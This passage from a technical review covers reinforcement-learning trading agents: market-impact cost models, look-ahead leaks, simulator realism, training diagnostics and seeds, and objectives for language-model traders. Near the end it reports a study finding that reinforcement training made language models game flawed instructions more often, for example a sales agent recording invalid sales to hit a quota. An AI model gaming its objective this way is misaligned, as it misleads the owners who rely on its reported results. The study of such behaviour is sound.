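| Queue-reactive model | The mix of later orders changes with the book | The basic version has no memory of past trades |
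| Generative model | The model produces different later orders | The response may have the wrong size or shape |

### Temporary and permanent impact

Researchers usually divide market impact into a temporary part, which disappears after the order is complete, and a permanent part, which remains because the trade has changed what others think the asset is worth. For a large order that a trader splits into many small ones, studies of real markets find that total impact roughly follows a square-root law,

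I = Yσ√(Q/V),

where I is the price change as a fraction of the price, σ is the daily volatility, Q is the size of the order, V is the daily trading volume and Y is a constant of about 0.5 to 1. With Y = 0.5 and a volatility of 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by 0.1%, or 10 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a per cent). An order four times as large moves it by 20 basis points.

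Simulators often use a simpler model named after Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss. In the version in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, buying x shares at price P costs the sum of three amounts:

- spread cost = εxP
- temporary impact cost = βσ(x/V)xP
- permanent impact cost = ½ασ(x/V)xP

Here ε is half the spread as a fraction of the price, set at 5 basis points by default, and α and β set the strength of the two kinds of impact. The trade also shifts the price by ασ(x/V)P for later trades. The factor of ½ is there because the price moves gradually while the order fills, so the trader pays about half of the shift on the average share. In this environment the "permanent" shift fades, with a default half-life of five days.

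Suppose a share costs $100, its volatility is 2%, 10 million shares trade each day, and α and β are both 1. Buying 100,000 shares costs $5,000 for the spread, $2,000 for temporary impact and $1,000 for permanent impact, a total of 8 basis points of the $10 million purchase. Buying 500,000 shares costs $100,000, or 20 basis points. A flat charge of 10 basis points would be too high for the small order and too low for the large one. It would match the modelled cost for an order of about 1.7% of daily volume.

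### How a flat cost teaches the wrong size

How the trading cost changes with trade size matters more than its average level. Suppose a trading signal earns 15 basis points per unit traded, and the simulator charges 10 per unit at every trade size. An agent that trades q units has an expected profit of 15q − 10q = 5q. Every extra unit adds 5, so the agent trades up to its limit. If the limit is 10 units, its expected profit is 50.

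Now suppose the true cost is 5 + 2q per unit. The profit is

15q − (5 + 2q)q = 10q − 2q².

At 10 units the profit is 100 − 200, a loss of 100. The most profitable size is 2.5 units, where the slope of the profit, 10 − 4q, is zero and the profit is 12.5.

The true cost at the best size, 2.5 units, is exactly 10 per unit, so a developer who measured costs there would have found the flat charge accurate. The agent would still have learned to trade four times that size. No other flat charge fixes this, because any charge below 15 makes the agent trade up to its limit and any charge above 15 stops it from trading.

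The choice of allowed sizes can cause a similar problem even when the cost is correct. If the agent can trade only 0, 5 or 10 units, its profits under the true cost are 0, 0 and −100. It will either stay out or trade 5 units for no profit, even though another size would be profitable.

### Five algorithms on the NASDAQ 100

*Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* tests how changing the cost model affects five standard algorithms (A2C, PPO, DDPG, SAC and TD3). The researchers trained each algorithm under two cost models, a flat 10 basis points and Almgren–Chriss. They used daily data on the NASDAQ 100 shares from January 2010 to January 2026 and kept the last tenth for testing.

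They repeated this for three tasks. In stock trading, the agent buys and sells shares it owns. In margin trading, it can also borrow and sell short. In portfolio optimisation, it chooses how much of the account to put in each stock. They ran each algorithm with default settings and with settings found by an automatic search, except in margin trading, where they left out TD3 and the search. The table shows the returns the study reports in figures.

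| Task | Algorithm | Return with flat cost | Return with Almgren–Chriss cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock trading, tuned | PPO | 34% | 25% |
| | TD3 | 24% | 30% |
| Stock trading, untuned | TD3 | 22% | 18% |
| Margin trading, untuned | A2C | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| | PPO | 15% | 9% |
| | DDPG (annual) | −11% | 2% |
| | SAC (annual) | −3% | −7% |
| Portfolio optimisation | PPO | 31% | 28% |
| | A2C | about 30% | about 30% |
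| | SAC | 30% | 29% |
| | DDPG | 28% | 27% |
| | TD3 | 26% | 32% |

An equal-weighted fund of the same index returned 19%. Every margin-trading agent did worse than the fund, and nearly every other agent did better. Among the tuned stock-trading agents, DDPG improved slightly with Almgren–Chriss costs, while A2C and SAC got slightly worse. The ranking changed most in portfolio optimisation, where TD3 moved from last place to first.

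Replacing the flat cost with Almgren–Chriss costs changed turnover most for untuned TD3 in stock trading. Its turnover fell from 19% of its portfolio a day to 1%, and its trading costs fell from about $200,000 a day to about $8,000. Its return fell from 22% to 18%, but its volatility fell from 17% to 12%, and its Sharpe ratio rose from 0.8 to 0.9. Tuned PPO changed much less. Its turnover fell from 1.3% to 1.1% a day and its largest drawdown from 20% to 16%, while its Sharpe ratio barely changed, from 1.06 to 1.03.

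The figures suggest that realistic costs were lower and so did not discourage trading. Tuned PPO's trading costs fell by 55% while its turnover fell by only about 15%, so its cost per dollar traded roughly halved. In margin trading, PPO's turnover was about 3% under both models, and its costs were 40% lower with Almgren–Chriss. Most orders were well under 1% of a share's daily volume, where the Almgren–Chriss cost is little more than the 5 basis points for the spread. In portfolio optimisation, tuned TD3 traded slightly more with Almgren–Chriss costs, at 1.77% a day compared with 1.51%.

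That makes the collapse in untuned TD3's turnover harder to explain. The agent may have tried very large orders early in training and learned to avoid them because they were expensive. The collapse may also be due to chance, because the study reports only one backtest for each combination.

Tuning had a large effect too. It cut SAC's turnover in stock trading from 5% to 2% a day under Almgren–Chriss costs and its trading costs by 82%. During training, untuned PPO's turnover rose from 2.2% to 7.9%, while tuned PPO's rose from 0.54% to 1.47%, so a more realistic cost model did not by itself stop the agent from trading more as training went on. The tuning search could also change the drawdown penalty and the time horizon of the Sharpe-based reward, so some of tuning's effect may come from changes to the reward.

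The researchers appear to have tested each agent with the same cost model it had trained with. If so, PPO's 34% return is after flat costs, and we don't know what the same agent would have earned after paying for its market impact. Testing both versions of each agent with Almgren–Chriss costs, over several seeds, would show how much return an agent loses by training in the simpler market.

### When the agent observes and when it trades

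A simulator also has to put observations and trades in the right order. Suppose a share opens at $100 and closes at $103. If the agent observes the whole day's prices and then trades at that day's opening price, it can buy at $100 already knowing that the price will rise. The agent will quickly learn to do this, because it earns more than any strategy that uses only the information available at the time of the trade.

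Saidd prevents this with a fixed sequence. The agent observes one hour's closing price and chooses an action, then the simulator fills the order at the next hour's opening price and values the account at that hour's close. Saidd also calculates the input scaling from the training data alone.

Some leaks matter far more than others. *When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six forecasting models on 439 US and 186 Chinese shares, changing one timing rule at a time. The models rank shares for a fixed trading rule and do not use reinforcement learning, but an agent could exploit the same leaks. With correct timing, a simple linear model forecasting US shares five days ahead had a Sharpe ratio of 0.68.

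| Timing error | Change in Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| The model uses the full day's data and trades at that day's opening price | +21.65 |
| The model's averages include prices from the next three days | +19.43 |
| Scaling of the inputs uses data from the whole period | 0.00 |
| The model trades at the same closing price it used for its forecast | −0.03 |

The opening-price leak also raised turnover from 0.746 to 1.697. A Sharpe ratio above 20 should make any developer suspicious, but a leak that affects only a few inputs might add only half a point to the ratio and be mistaken for skill.

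The small effect of trading at the same close seems to conflict with *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (2026), which warns, citing earlier work, that this choice can make an unusable strategy look profitable. Both can be right, since the effect probably depends on how long the signal stays useful. An overnight delay does little harm to a five-day forecast but may make a one-minute forecast worthless.

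Developers can test for leaks of future data by altering that data and rerunning the simulation. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a benchmark for traders built on language models, replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones and replays the agent's recorded replies. If any observation before that day changes, the run fails. To test this check, the researchers planted four leaks, including a time-zone error that made headlines appear four hours early and a dating error that made 5% of them appear three days early.

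This kind of check covers only what the agent observes, so it could miss the opening-price leak. An observation made at the end of the day may correctly include that day's close. The error is filling the resulting order at a price from that morning, so developers also need to check that each fill comes after the latest information used to place the order.

### Fills, limits and endings

When a simulator ignores the queue for limit orders, the extra fills tend to be profitable. Suppose an agent offers to buy at $99.98, behind orders for 900 shares. If 500 shares trade at that price and the price then rises, a real exchange would not fill the agent's order, but the simulator would. If 2,000 shares trade and the price then falls, both would fill it. The simulator therefore adds winning trades without the matching losses. Even order-book data may leave the queue partly unknown. Frey and colleagues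 start from a snapshot that gives only the total quantity at each price, so they treat each total as a single order.

Market orders can fail too, because other traders react to the same signal. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi, 2026) studied four US shares priced at around $30. A fast trader needed about 29 microseconds to receive an update and get an order back to the exchange, and roughly a quarter of events followed the previous one too quickly to be a reaction to it. Many of these events probably came from traders racing to use the same information. In one of the paper's simulations, the agent's order therefore fails if another event arrives before the order can reach the exchange. A stronger signal is likely to attract more competitors, so a simulator that always fills the order overstates profits most when the signal is strongest.

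The effect of a position limit depends on whether the simulated market includes price impact. Noble and colleagues tested a strategy that follows a predictive signal, with different limits on how many shares it could hold. Without impact, profit rose steadily with the limit. With impact, profit levelled off or fell once the position was large enough to move the price against the strategy. In a market without impact, the limit alone may determine the position's size, so a developer who sets it without much thought is in effect choosing the agent's policy by hand.

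Other settings determine what the agent can do. Frey and colleagues let their execution agent choose how much to offer at each of four prices, ranging from one that trades immediately to one deeper in the book, where the order waits. An agent limited to market orders could never learn to save the spread by waiting. In Saidd's currency market, a larger set of actions raised the return but lowered the Sharpe ratio. Saidd also charges interest on positions held overnight and closes every position if the account falls too low, so holding a large losing position has consequences that a simpler market would leave out.

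The simulator also needs a rule for any position left at the end of an episode. Frey and colleagues give their agent 30 minutes and, one minute before the end, submit a market order for whatever remains. Suppose an agent has to sell 10 units, each order of q units costs 5 + 2q basis points per unit, and the price recovers fully between orders. Four orders of 2.5 units cost 100 in total, while one forced order of 10 units costs 250. With a flat cost of 10 basis points per unit, both cost 100, so the agent has no reason to avoid the forced sale. If the simulator values a position-taking agent's final position at the mid-price without selling it, the agent can end every episode with a large position and never pay to close it.

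Errors in the code can look like differences between strategies. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) compares backtesting programs on 15 strategies, including one that trades every day at zero cost. If the programs agree exactly on that strategy, any disagreement on the others must come from how they calculate costs. Developers can use the same check on a training environment before training an agent in it.

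### How to judge a simulator

Most tests of a simulator check whether its spreads, trading volumes and price changes have the same distributions as in real data. These checks are useful, but a replay of historical data passes them perfectly without reacting to the agent. *LOB-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for generative models of order flow, itself notes that a realistic simulation should depart from the historical data when an agent trades.

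A simulated market can match the statistics of real trading and still respond unrealistically to a large order. Noble and colleagues' basic queue-reactive model closely matched the real mix of orders, the average volatility and most five-minute price changes. But when they simulated a large order, its price impact grew in direct proportion to the quantity traded and stayed at its peak afterwards. In real markets, impact grows more slowly as the order gets larger, and partly reverses once the order is complete.

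They corrected this by giving the market a memory of recent trades,

φ = Σ G(age) × (±√size),

with a plus sign for purchases and a minus sign for sales. The weight G = (1 + age/50)^(−3/2), with age in seconds, makes a trade from 50 seconds ago count about 35% as much as a new one. After net buying, the simulator multiplies the weight on sell trades by e^(mφ), which pushes the price back down. The new model produced a realistic rise and partial reversal, but this is weak evidence that it is right, because the researchers chose m to match a theoretical curve with that shape.

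Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, ran a stricter test on five generative models and five Nasdaq shares. They gave each model a stretch of real orders and then inserted 100 market orders, spaced to make up about 10% of all market orders. They did this once with purchases and once with sales, and measured impact as half the difference between the two price changes, which removes any drift common to both runs. They also ran blind versions, in which the inserted orders filled but the model received no information about them, so only the mechanics of the order book could produce impact.

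All five models reacted on every share, with a peak impact at least three times that of the blind version. None reacted realistically. Under the square-root law, impact grows with order size to the power δ = 0.5, but the models' values of δ ranged from 0.63 to 1.21. Doubling an order should raise its impact by about 41%, but at δ = 0.93, the highest value for shares in the chipmaker AMD, the increase is about 91%. The impact on AMD was also four to seventeen times too strong for the size of the order.

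The simulated prices did not recover properly either. Real impact falls to about two-thirds of its peak within one or two times the duration of the order. On AMD, four of the five simulated prices stayed above their peak after the inserted orders stopped. The fifth fell, but that model's price drifted downwards even without inserted orders. An execution agent trained in such a market would learn that trading is very expensive and that pausing between orders does not help. An agent that takes positions could learn to sell short and profit from the drift, which exists only in the simulator. Impact with the wrong shape may also let an agent profit by moving the price with its own orders.

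Simulators that matched market statistics more closely did not reliably react to trades more realistically. Across the simulators, the correlation between statistical accuracy and closeness to the square-root law was +0.54 for Alphabet shares and −0.71 for Microsoft shares. Nigmatulin and colleagues suspect that the models cannot retain enough of the past to return to the earlier price, but they have not confirmed this, and two versions with longer memories also failed. Their test covers one month of data and one rate of trading, so the exact numbers may differ under other conditions.

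Some developers now include impact in their own checks, as in *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive* (2025). But according to *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025), it was still unclear what reinforcement learning can achieve in markets where impact arises from the order flow itself.

A developer can start by running the same policy in simulators with opposite errors. Replay makes large orders too cheap, while the generative models in this test make them too expensive, so a policy that works in both depends less on either error. A firm that already trades can also compare simulated impact with its own records of past orders. Those records can overstate impact, because firms tend to buy when they expect the price to rise, and some of the rise after a purchase would have happened anyway.

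## Running the training

After setting up the reward and the market, the developer still has to choose a learning algorithm, its settings, a random seed, how long to train and which checkpoint to keep. The choice of algorithm alone can determine whether an agent trades at all, as with the rational traders of Aldridge and colleagues.

### How the algorithms learn

Value-based algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the discounted return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the highest estimate for the next state, discounted by γ. The agent then picks the action with the highest Q. This works for a short list of actions, such as the three positions of Huang's currency agent, but taking the maximum favours actions whose value is overestimated.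 If ten order sizes all have a true value of zero and the estimates contain random errors, the highest estimate will usually be positive, so the agent will trade when it has no expected gain.

Policy-gradient algorithms skip this ranking and change the probabilities of actions directly, raising those that led to good returns. The trouble is noise, because a lucky price move also makes the trade before it more likely. Actor-critic algorithms reduce the noise with two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates V(s), the expected return from state s. The actor learns from the advantage,

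A = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Suppose γ is 1, the critic's estimate is 10 for the current state and 8 for the next, and a trade earns 1. The advantage is −1, so the update makes the trade less likely. If the estimate for the next state were 10, the advantage would be +1 and the update would make the trade more likely. A small error in the critic's estimates can therefore push the actor in the wrong direction.

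PPO is an actor-critic algorithm that also limits each update. With the common clipping setting of 0.2, its objective stops rewarding further change once an action's probability has moved about 20% in the favoured direction. PPO and A2C learn from the current policy's own trades, while DDPG, TD3 and SAC can also reuse old ones. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, which counters the overestimation caused by choosing actions with the highest estimated value.

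In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading* (2026, text dated 2021), Wang and Zhang trained all five algorithms on 20 large US shares with the same reward, the change in the account's value. Annual returns over 2019–2020 ranged from 20.5% for A2C to 55.5% for DDPG. They found DDPG brittle and do not report how much results varied between runs, so much of its lead may come from tuning and luck. The choice of algorithm can also affect whether several agents learn to coordinate, but testing this requires more than one learning agent.

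Every algorithm needs exploration, which means sometimes trying actions other than the one the agent currently rates highest. Because these trials cost money, a market maker can learn not to trade, as Nand and Guney's first agent apparently did. Lejmi (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, tried to prevent this by giving the agent more inputs and a wider choice of quotes, and by limiting inventory with a cap and a loss stop instead of a penalty. The new agent quoted more often and lost less than the standard one on unseen markets. It still lost money, and each configuration was run with only one seed.

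### A game with a known answer

The broker game that Wong and Campajola used has a known solution, so they could tell a poor training run from a market with no profit in it. The game has 5,000 steps, and at each one the broker chooses a trading rate ν between −100 and 100. Its inventory Q changes at the rate ν − η − ξ, where η is the buying rate of a client with private information and ξ is that of the other clients. Trading costs 0.0012ν² per unit of time and moves the price permanently. At the end, the broker's payoff is its cash plus the value of its inventory, minus Q². The best trading rate is

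ν* = P₁Q + P₂Q′ + P₃Y + g₁α + g₂ξ,

where Q′ is the informed client's inventory, Y is the accumulated price impact and α is the informed client's signal about the price. The five coefficients depend only on the time left, so the right action is just a weighted sum of five numbers.

The payoff comes at the end, but PPO needs a reward at every step. For this reward, Wong and Campajola used the expected change in cash plus inventory value minus squared inventory. They left out the unpredictable part of each price move, which averages zero and would only have added noise. On average, the rewards add up to the true payoff, and a numerical check confirmed the underlying identity to machine precision. Dividing time into steps changed the best trading rate by about 0.003, compared with PPO's typical error of about 20 with random client orders.

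This reward works only without discounting, so γ was 1. It penalises the broker as its squared inventory grows and returns the penalty as the inventory shrinks. With Huang's γ of 0.99, a penalty returned 100 steps later would offset only 37% of the original, and the broker would learn to avoid inventory that it ought to hold for a while.

The table shows the average payoffs with random client orders. The right-hand column is for a harder version that hides the informed client's inventory and signal from the broker.

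| Broker | Full information | Partial information |
|---|---|---|
| Known formula (with estimates for hidden values) | 0.1303 | 0.1297 |
| PPO without memory | −7.06 | −21.68 |
| PPO with memory | −39.19 | −24.11 |

A rough calculation from the game's settings, ignoring the informed client, puts a broker that never trades at about −40. The agent with memory and full information therefore did about as well as one that ignored its inventory. The simpler agent learned most of the task but did far worse than the formula.

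Hiding information should make memory more useful, because the broker can work out the informed client's past orders from changes in its own inventory. The formula with estimates worked them out this way and lost only 0.0006. PPO with memory did not, and it scored better with less information than with more. Giving the network memory was not enough for it to learn which information to keep.

### Finding the cause

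As a supervised check, Wong and Campajola tested the networks that had learned to imitate the correct action in the game without random client orders, both on new examples and in control of the simulator. The simpler network's typical error was 2.3 on the new examples and 2.1 when its own actions determined what happened next. The network with memory did about as well on the examples, but its error rose to at least 11.9 with every seed when it controlled the simulator, so testing on examples alone would have missed this failure. The formula for the game with random orders adds only one term, so the simpler network could probably represent that too, but the experiment does not prove it.

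They then changed one part of the training at a time, using five seeds for each version. Removing a small correction for the length of each step changed the average payoff by +1.48 (95% interval −7.34 to 10.31). Removing the share price, which the best action does not depend on, from the inputs changed it by −1.09 (95% interval −8.56 to 6.37). Neither change had a consistent effect.

Multiplying the reward by 100 lowered the average payoff by 29.24, from −5.75 in this set of runs to −34.99, and made the result worse with every seed. In theory this change is harmless, because it multiplies every policy's score by the same number. A developer makes the same change by measuring profit in cents instead of dollars. The likely explanation is that the critic's errors grew with the reward while the training settings capped the size of each update, so less of each update went to improving the actor.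 Wong and Campajola did not test this explanation, but the critic's predictions became much less accurate.

Even with the original reward, the critic ranked nearby actions little better than chance (51.7% correct). In each of 120 situations, the researchers compared trading rates 10 above and 10 below the agent's choice. They simulated the rest of the game 32 times after each rate, using the same random market moves for both. In 49 situations the simulations could not show which rate was better, and in the other 71 the critic was right 49.3% of the time.

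The same kind of critic could explain about 93% of the variation in returns between situations. These results are compatible because a difference of 20 in the trading rate, held for one step, changes inventory by only 0.004 units. A critic can reliably distinguish a broker in serious trouble from one with a balanced book and still give no useful estimate of what those 0.004 units are worth, which is the estimate the actor's training depends on. Developers who monitor only the critic's overall accuracy would miss this problem.

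Exploration may also have contributed. The simpler agent that came close to the formula in the game without random orders started with much wider exploration, with a standard deviation of about 20 in its trading rate instead of 1. The random orders were therefore not the only difference between the two training setups.

### Shaping the reward without changing the best policy

If the reward gives too little guidance, a developer can add rewards for intermediate steps, but a careless addition changes the task. Suppose an agent receives a bonus of 1 whenever it closes a position, and opening and closing one costs 0.4. It can then earn 0.6 per round trip by repeatedly opening and closing positions.

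Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The developer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that describes how promising each state is, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Their theorem states that this leaves the set of best policies unchanged. To see why, add up the discounted extra rewards over T steps:

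[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. If the potential is zero in the final state, the total is −Φ(s₀). Every policy that starts in the same state gets this amount, so adding it cannot change their order. Conversely, no other extra reward based on single steps is safe in every environment, although some are safe in particular ones.

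In the example, the developer could set Φ to 1 when the agent has no position and 0 when it has one, with γ equal to 1. Opening a position now subtracts 1 from the reward and closing it adds 1, so the round trip loses 0.4, as it should. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the potential must be zero in the final state. If the developer forgets this, an agent that finishes without a position scores 1 more than an agent that finishes with one, so guidance that was meant to be harmless penalises ending with inventory. If the owner wants such a penalty, it belongs in the intended objective.

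Wong and Campajola could use the ideal potential, the expected payoff under the best policy (leaving aside the limit on trading rates), because they had solved the game. With this potential, the expected reward at each step is zero for the best action and falls with the square of the distance from it, so an agent can tell which action is best without looking ahead. They trained five pairs of agents, each pair with the same initial network and market paths, and shaped the reward for one agent in each pair. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and helped in three of the five pairs. The interval runs from a substantial loss to a gain that would close nearly the whole gap, so five pairs are too few to show whether shaping helps.

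The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach the best policy. It compares the exact average returns of finished policies, while a training algorithm works from noisy samples and improves one policy in small steps. The original and shaped rewards can have the same best policy, and the algorithm can still get stuck far from it with either one. In the broker game, shaping raised the standard deviation of the reward at each step by about 75%, which may have offset the benefit of its clearer guidance.

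An agent's initial value estimates also affect how well it learns. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for simple value-based learners, adding potential-based rewards is equivalent to adding the potential to the initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the ideal potential on a 25-by-25 grid where an agent had to walk from one corner to the opposite corner. The agent learned quickly when all Q-values started at 0, but when they started at 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. At 1, untried actions look better than the correct one, and at −1, the agent can keep repeating whichever poor action it tries first.

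### Starting from a good policy

A developer who already has a sensible policy can train an agent to adjust it. Wong and Campajola kept a trading formula designed for the original trading cost, halved that cost, and let PPO learn a correction to add to the formula's trading rate. The unchanged formula earned 0.2963, the adjusted policy 0.3015 and the best possible policy 0.5301. All five seeds improved on the formula, but the adjustment closed only 2.22% of the gap to the best possible policy. It brought no clear gain when the cost rose by half or stayed the same. With the halved cost, the correction never exceeded 1.41 on the test paths, so the method was safe mainly because it changed so little. Exploring more widely made all five adjusted policies worse.

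PPO can also make a good starting policy much worse. Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026), in *Beyond Model Capacity*, trained agents to hold 15 of 103 Taiwanese shares at a time, at a cost of 0.15% for each purchase or sale. The reward was the log return after costs minus the return of an equal-weighted portfolio. The agent cannot influence the equal-weighted portfolio's return, so subtracting it does not change how policies rank. Over the training years, a typical random portfolio of 15 shares, bought once and never traded, scored 0.92 on this reward, while the median of 100 PPO agents was −10.98. PPO therefore failed to optimise the reward it was trained on, which is a separate problem from whether that reward was a good objective.

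Lin and colleagues showed that the network could do better by training it to imitate a simple rule that buys recent winners. Of 32 such runs, 25 beat buying and holding the whole list over the test period. They already knew that the rule had worked in that period, so the result shows what the network can represent but is little evidence of future profit. They then trained eight of these networks further with PPO, and the median score on the training reward fell from 0.89 to −8.40.

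Exploration was part of the problem. Switching on PPO's usual random noise, without any training, lowered the eight networks' median score from 0.89 to −8.59. The agents still held mostly the same shares, but their daily turnover rose from 0.215 to 0.499 of the portfolio. The noise probably kept pushing shares near the cut-off in and out of the top 15, and each swap cost money. Cutting the noise by almost three-quarters did not save any of the eight policies, so exploration cannot be the whole explanation.

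Another possible cause is the way PPO assigned credit. The network produced 104 numbers at each step, but only those for the 15 chosen shares determined the portfolio weights. When Lin and colleagues based the updates on the chosen shares alone, five of the eight agents ended with a higher score than they started with. This is the most promising fix in the study, though the evidence comes from eight runs scored on the training data.

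### Seeds and checkpoints

The 100 agents in this study differed only in their random seeds. Buying and holding returned 240% over the test period. The median agent returned 190%, 29 agents beat buying and holding, and two returned 1,128% and 2,222%. A developer who had run only one of those two seeds would have reported a return far above what the setup typically produces.

Fixing the seed did not make the result repeatable either. Five runs with one seed ranged from 83 percentage points below buying and holding to 307 above it. The graphics processor can add numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting rounding differences can change which share comes fifteenth. That changes the trades, and so the data for the next update. Developers can force a fixed order, which slows training, but results will still differ between seeds.

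*AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (2026) reports a similar problem with a PPO system that searches for trading signals. On the same test data, its Sharpe ratio was 1.33 with one seed and −3.06 with another, and averaged −0.76 over three seeds. Five seeds, the usual number in the trading studies described so far, may still be too few. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites work by Agarwal and colleagues on video games, in which comparisons based on five runs per game wrongly showed a difference more than half the time.

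One remedy is to average the agents instead of choosing between them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* averages the portfolio weights of five networks. With just two networks, if one puts 10% into a share and the other puts in 2%, the combined portfolio holds 6%. Averaging reduces dependence on a lucky seed, but it creates a policy that no single training run produced, so the developer has to test the average itself.

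Longer training does not always help. Wong and Campajola saved a checkpoint every 400,000 steps because PPO's performance can deteriorate late in training, and kept the one with the best average payoff on 50 separate market paths. Lin and colleagues chose checkpoints by their results in three later years, which raised the number of PPO agents that beat buying and holding from 18 to 29. The chosen checkpoints scored slightly worse on the training reward, so the selection rule and the reward favoured different checkpoints. Among the networks trained by imitation, the same rule lowered the number that beat buying and holding from 31 to 25 out of 32. Choosing the best of many seeds or checkpoints also makes the chosen agent look more skilled than it is, so its results need a statistical correction.

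### Retraining when the market changes

Markets change, so many developers retrain their agents on newer data. In *FinSMART* (2026), a system that trades on the tone of financial news had a cumulative return of 406% when retrained every six months, compared with 265% when trained only on articles up to the end of 2018. The data end in June 2021, so the comparison covers only a few retrainings.

Wang and Zhang got mixed results when they retrained their agents on all earlier data before each new part of the test period. A2C's annual return rose from 20.5% to 29.8% and PPO's from 27.9% to 32.2%. TD3's barely changed, and DDPG's fell from 55.5% to 29.8%. Wang and Zhang suspect that settings tuned for one DDPG run did not suit the later ones. Results vary with the random seed and settings each time an agent is trained, so a retrained agent can be worse than the old one even though its data are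 more recent.

Continuing to train an old agent takes less computation than training a new one from scratch, but later agents may inherit a policy that did well only by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) trains five agents with different seeds on five years of data, then uses the one that performs best in the following year as the starting point for the next five agents, even if its result was luck. *Your Offline Policy is Not Trustworthy* (2025) warns that simple fine-tuning of trading agents often fails to improve their test results.

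Further training can also erase what the agent learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. An agent that learned to cut its positions in a crash may lose that behaviour after several calm years of updates, and a test on recent data would not reveal the loss. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found forgetting in all three types of agent it tested on controlling physical systems. Mixing old experience into the new training showed promise as a remedy.

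Old data are not always worth keeping, though. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Thompson and Konidaris, 2026) found that, with simulated robots, discarding old data helped after a large permanent change but did harm when the earlier conditions returned. Neither study involved trading, but the same distinction applies to markets. If an exchange permanently changes its fees, older examples reflect the wrong costs. But crashes and calm periods recur, so an agent needs examples of both.

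Simulated data can supplement a short history. *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training schemes over ten matched seeds. Agents trained first on a mixture of simulated and historical data, and then on historical data alone, traded much less than agents trained only on historical data, while their returns held up. Training on simulated data alone did worse than training on simulated data and then on historical data. The test covered only 22 periods, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

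### How to diagnose a poor training run

A developer whose agent performs badly can look for the cause in this order:

1. Train the agent in a simple market with a known best policy. If it fails there, more market data will not help. If it succeeds, add one complication at a time, such as random client orders or hidden information, until it fails.
2. Train the same network to imitate the known policy, then let it trade on its own. If it can't copy the policy, the network or its inputs need to change. If it can, the fault probably lies in how the agent learns from rewards.
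3. Score the agent on its own training reward against trivial policies, such as never trading or buying once and holding. Do this with exploration switched on and off, to separate a bad policy from the cost of random trades.
4. Choose pairs of similar actions and simulate what follows each one many times, using the same market moves for both. If the critic cannot pick the better action more often than chance, the actor has little to learn from.
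5. Run several seeds, report all of them, and repeat at least one seed to see whether the result is reproducible.
6. Change one setting at a time, and include a fresh run of the unchanged settings among the candidates. When Lin and colleagues tuned their agent, the best new setting beat the original by 13.4 percentage points in validation over five seeds. Running the original settings again with five seeds gave 8.2 of those points without any change at all.

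## Setting objectives for language-model traders

A trader built on a large language model often has no reward formula. The developer takes a model already trained to continue text, describes the job in a prompt (the written instructions it receives before each decision) and connects its replies to a trading account. The agent still has an objective, but it comes from several sources, and nobody can write it as a formula such as profit minus a drawdown penalty.

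### Where the objective comes from

The first source is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text and picks up habits that carry over into trading. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, put language models into a laboratory market known for bubbles and crashes when people trade in it. The models did not reliably produce large bubbles, and their strategies varied less than people's.

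Fine-tuning, or further training for particular tasks, changes these habits. Many recent models go through reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of open models before and after such training. The training raised the rate at which the models exploited flaws in their instructions by 32% to 170%. In one of the eight tests, a sales agent can reach its quarterly quota only by recording invalid sales. A trading agent with a monthly profit target could face a similar incentive.

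The prompt describes the strategy, and the agent's tools limit how it can carry that strategy out. An agent whose account doesn't allow short selling can't bet on a price fall, whatever strategy is in its prompt. The agent also reads feedback such as its balance, its past trades and sometimes its own notes, so its behaviour can change from day to day without retraining.

The model fills in whatever the developer leaves unspecified. In the tests in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, all six models lost less than the S&P 500 fund SPY in 2022 because they held less stock. An owner could easily mistake the smaller losses for skill at timing the market. The study recommends setting limits on cash and market exposure in both the prompt and the account. The account limit matters more because it holds even if the model doesn't follow the prompt.

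### Training a language model on market returns

A developer can also train the model directly on profit. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Trade-R1* with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On each trading day, the model received about 30,000 tokens (pieces of words) of news, market data and interviews, and one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for companies with sustainable dividends. It then wrote out its reasoning and chose a portfolio of Chinese shares. The reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten days, minus the return of a Chinese share index and 0.3% for trading costs.

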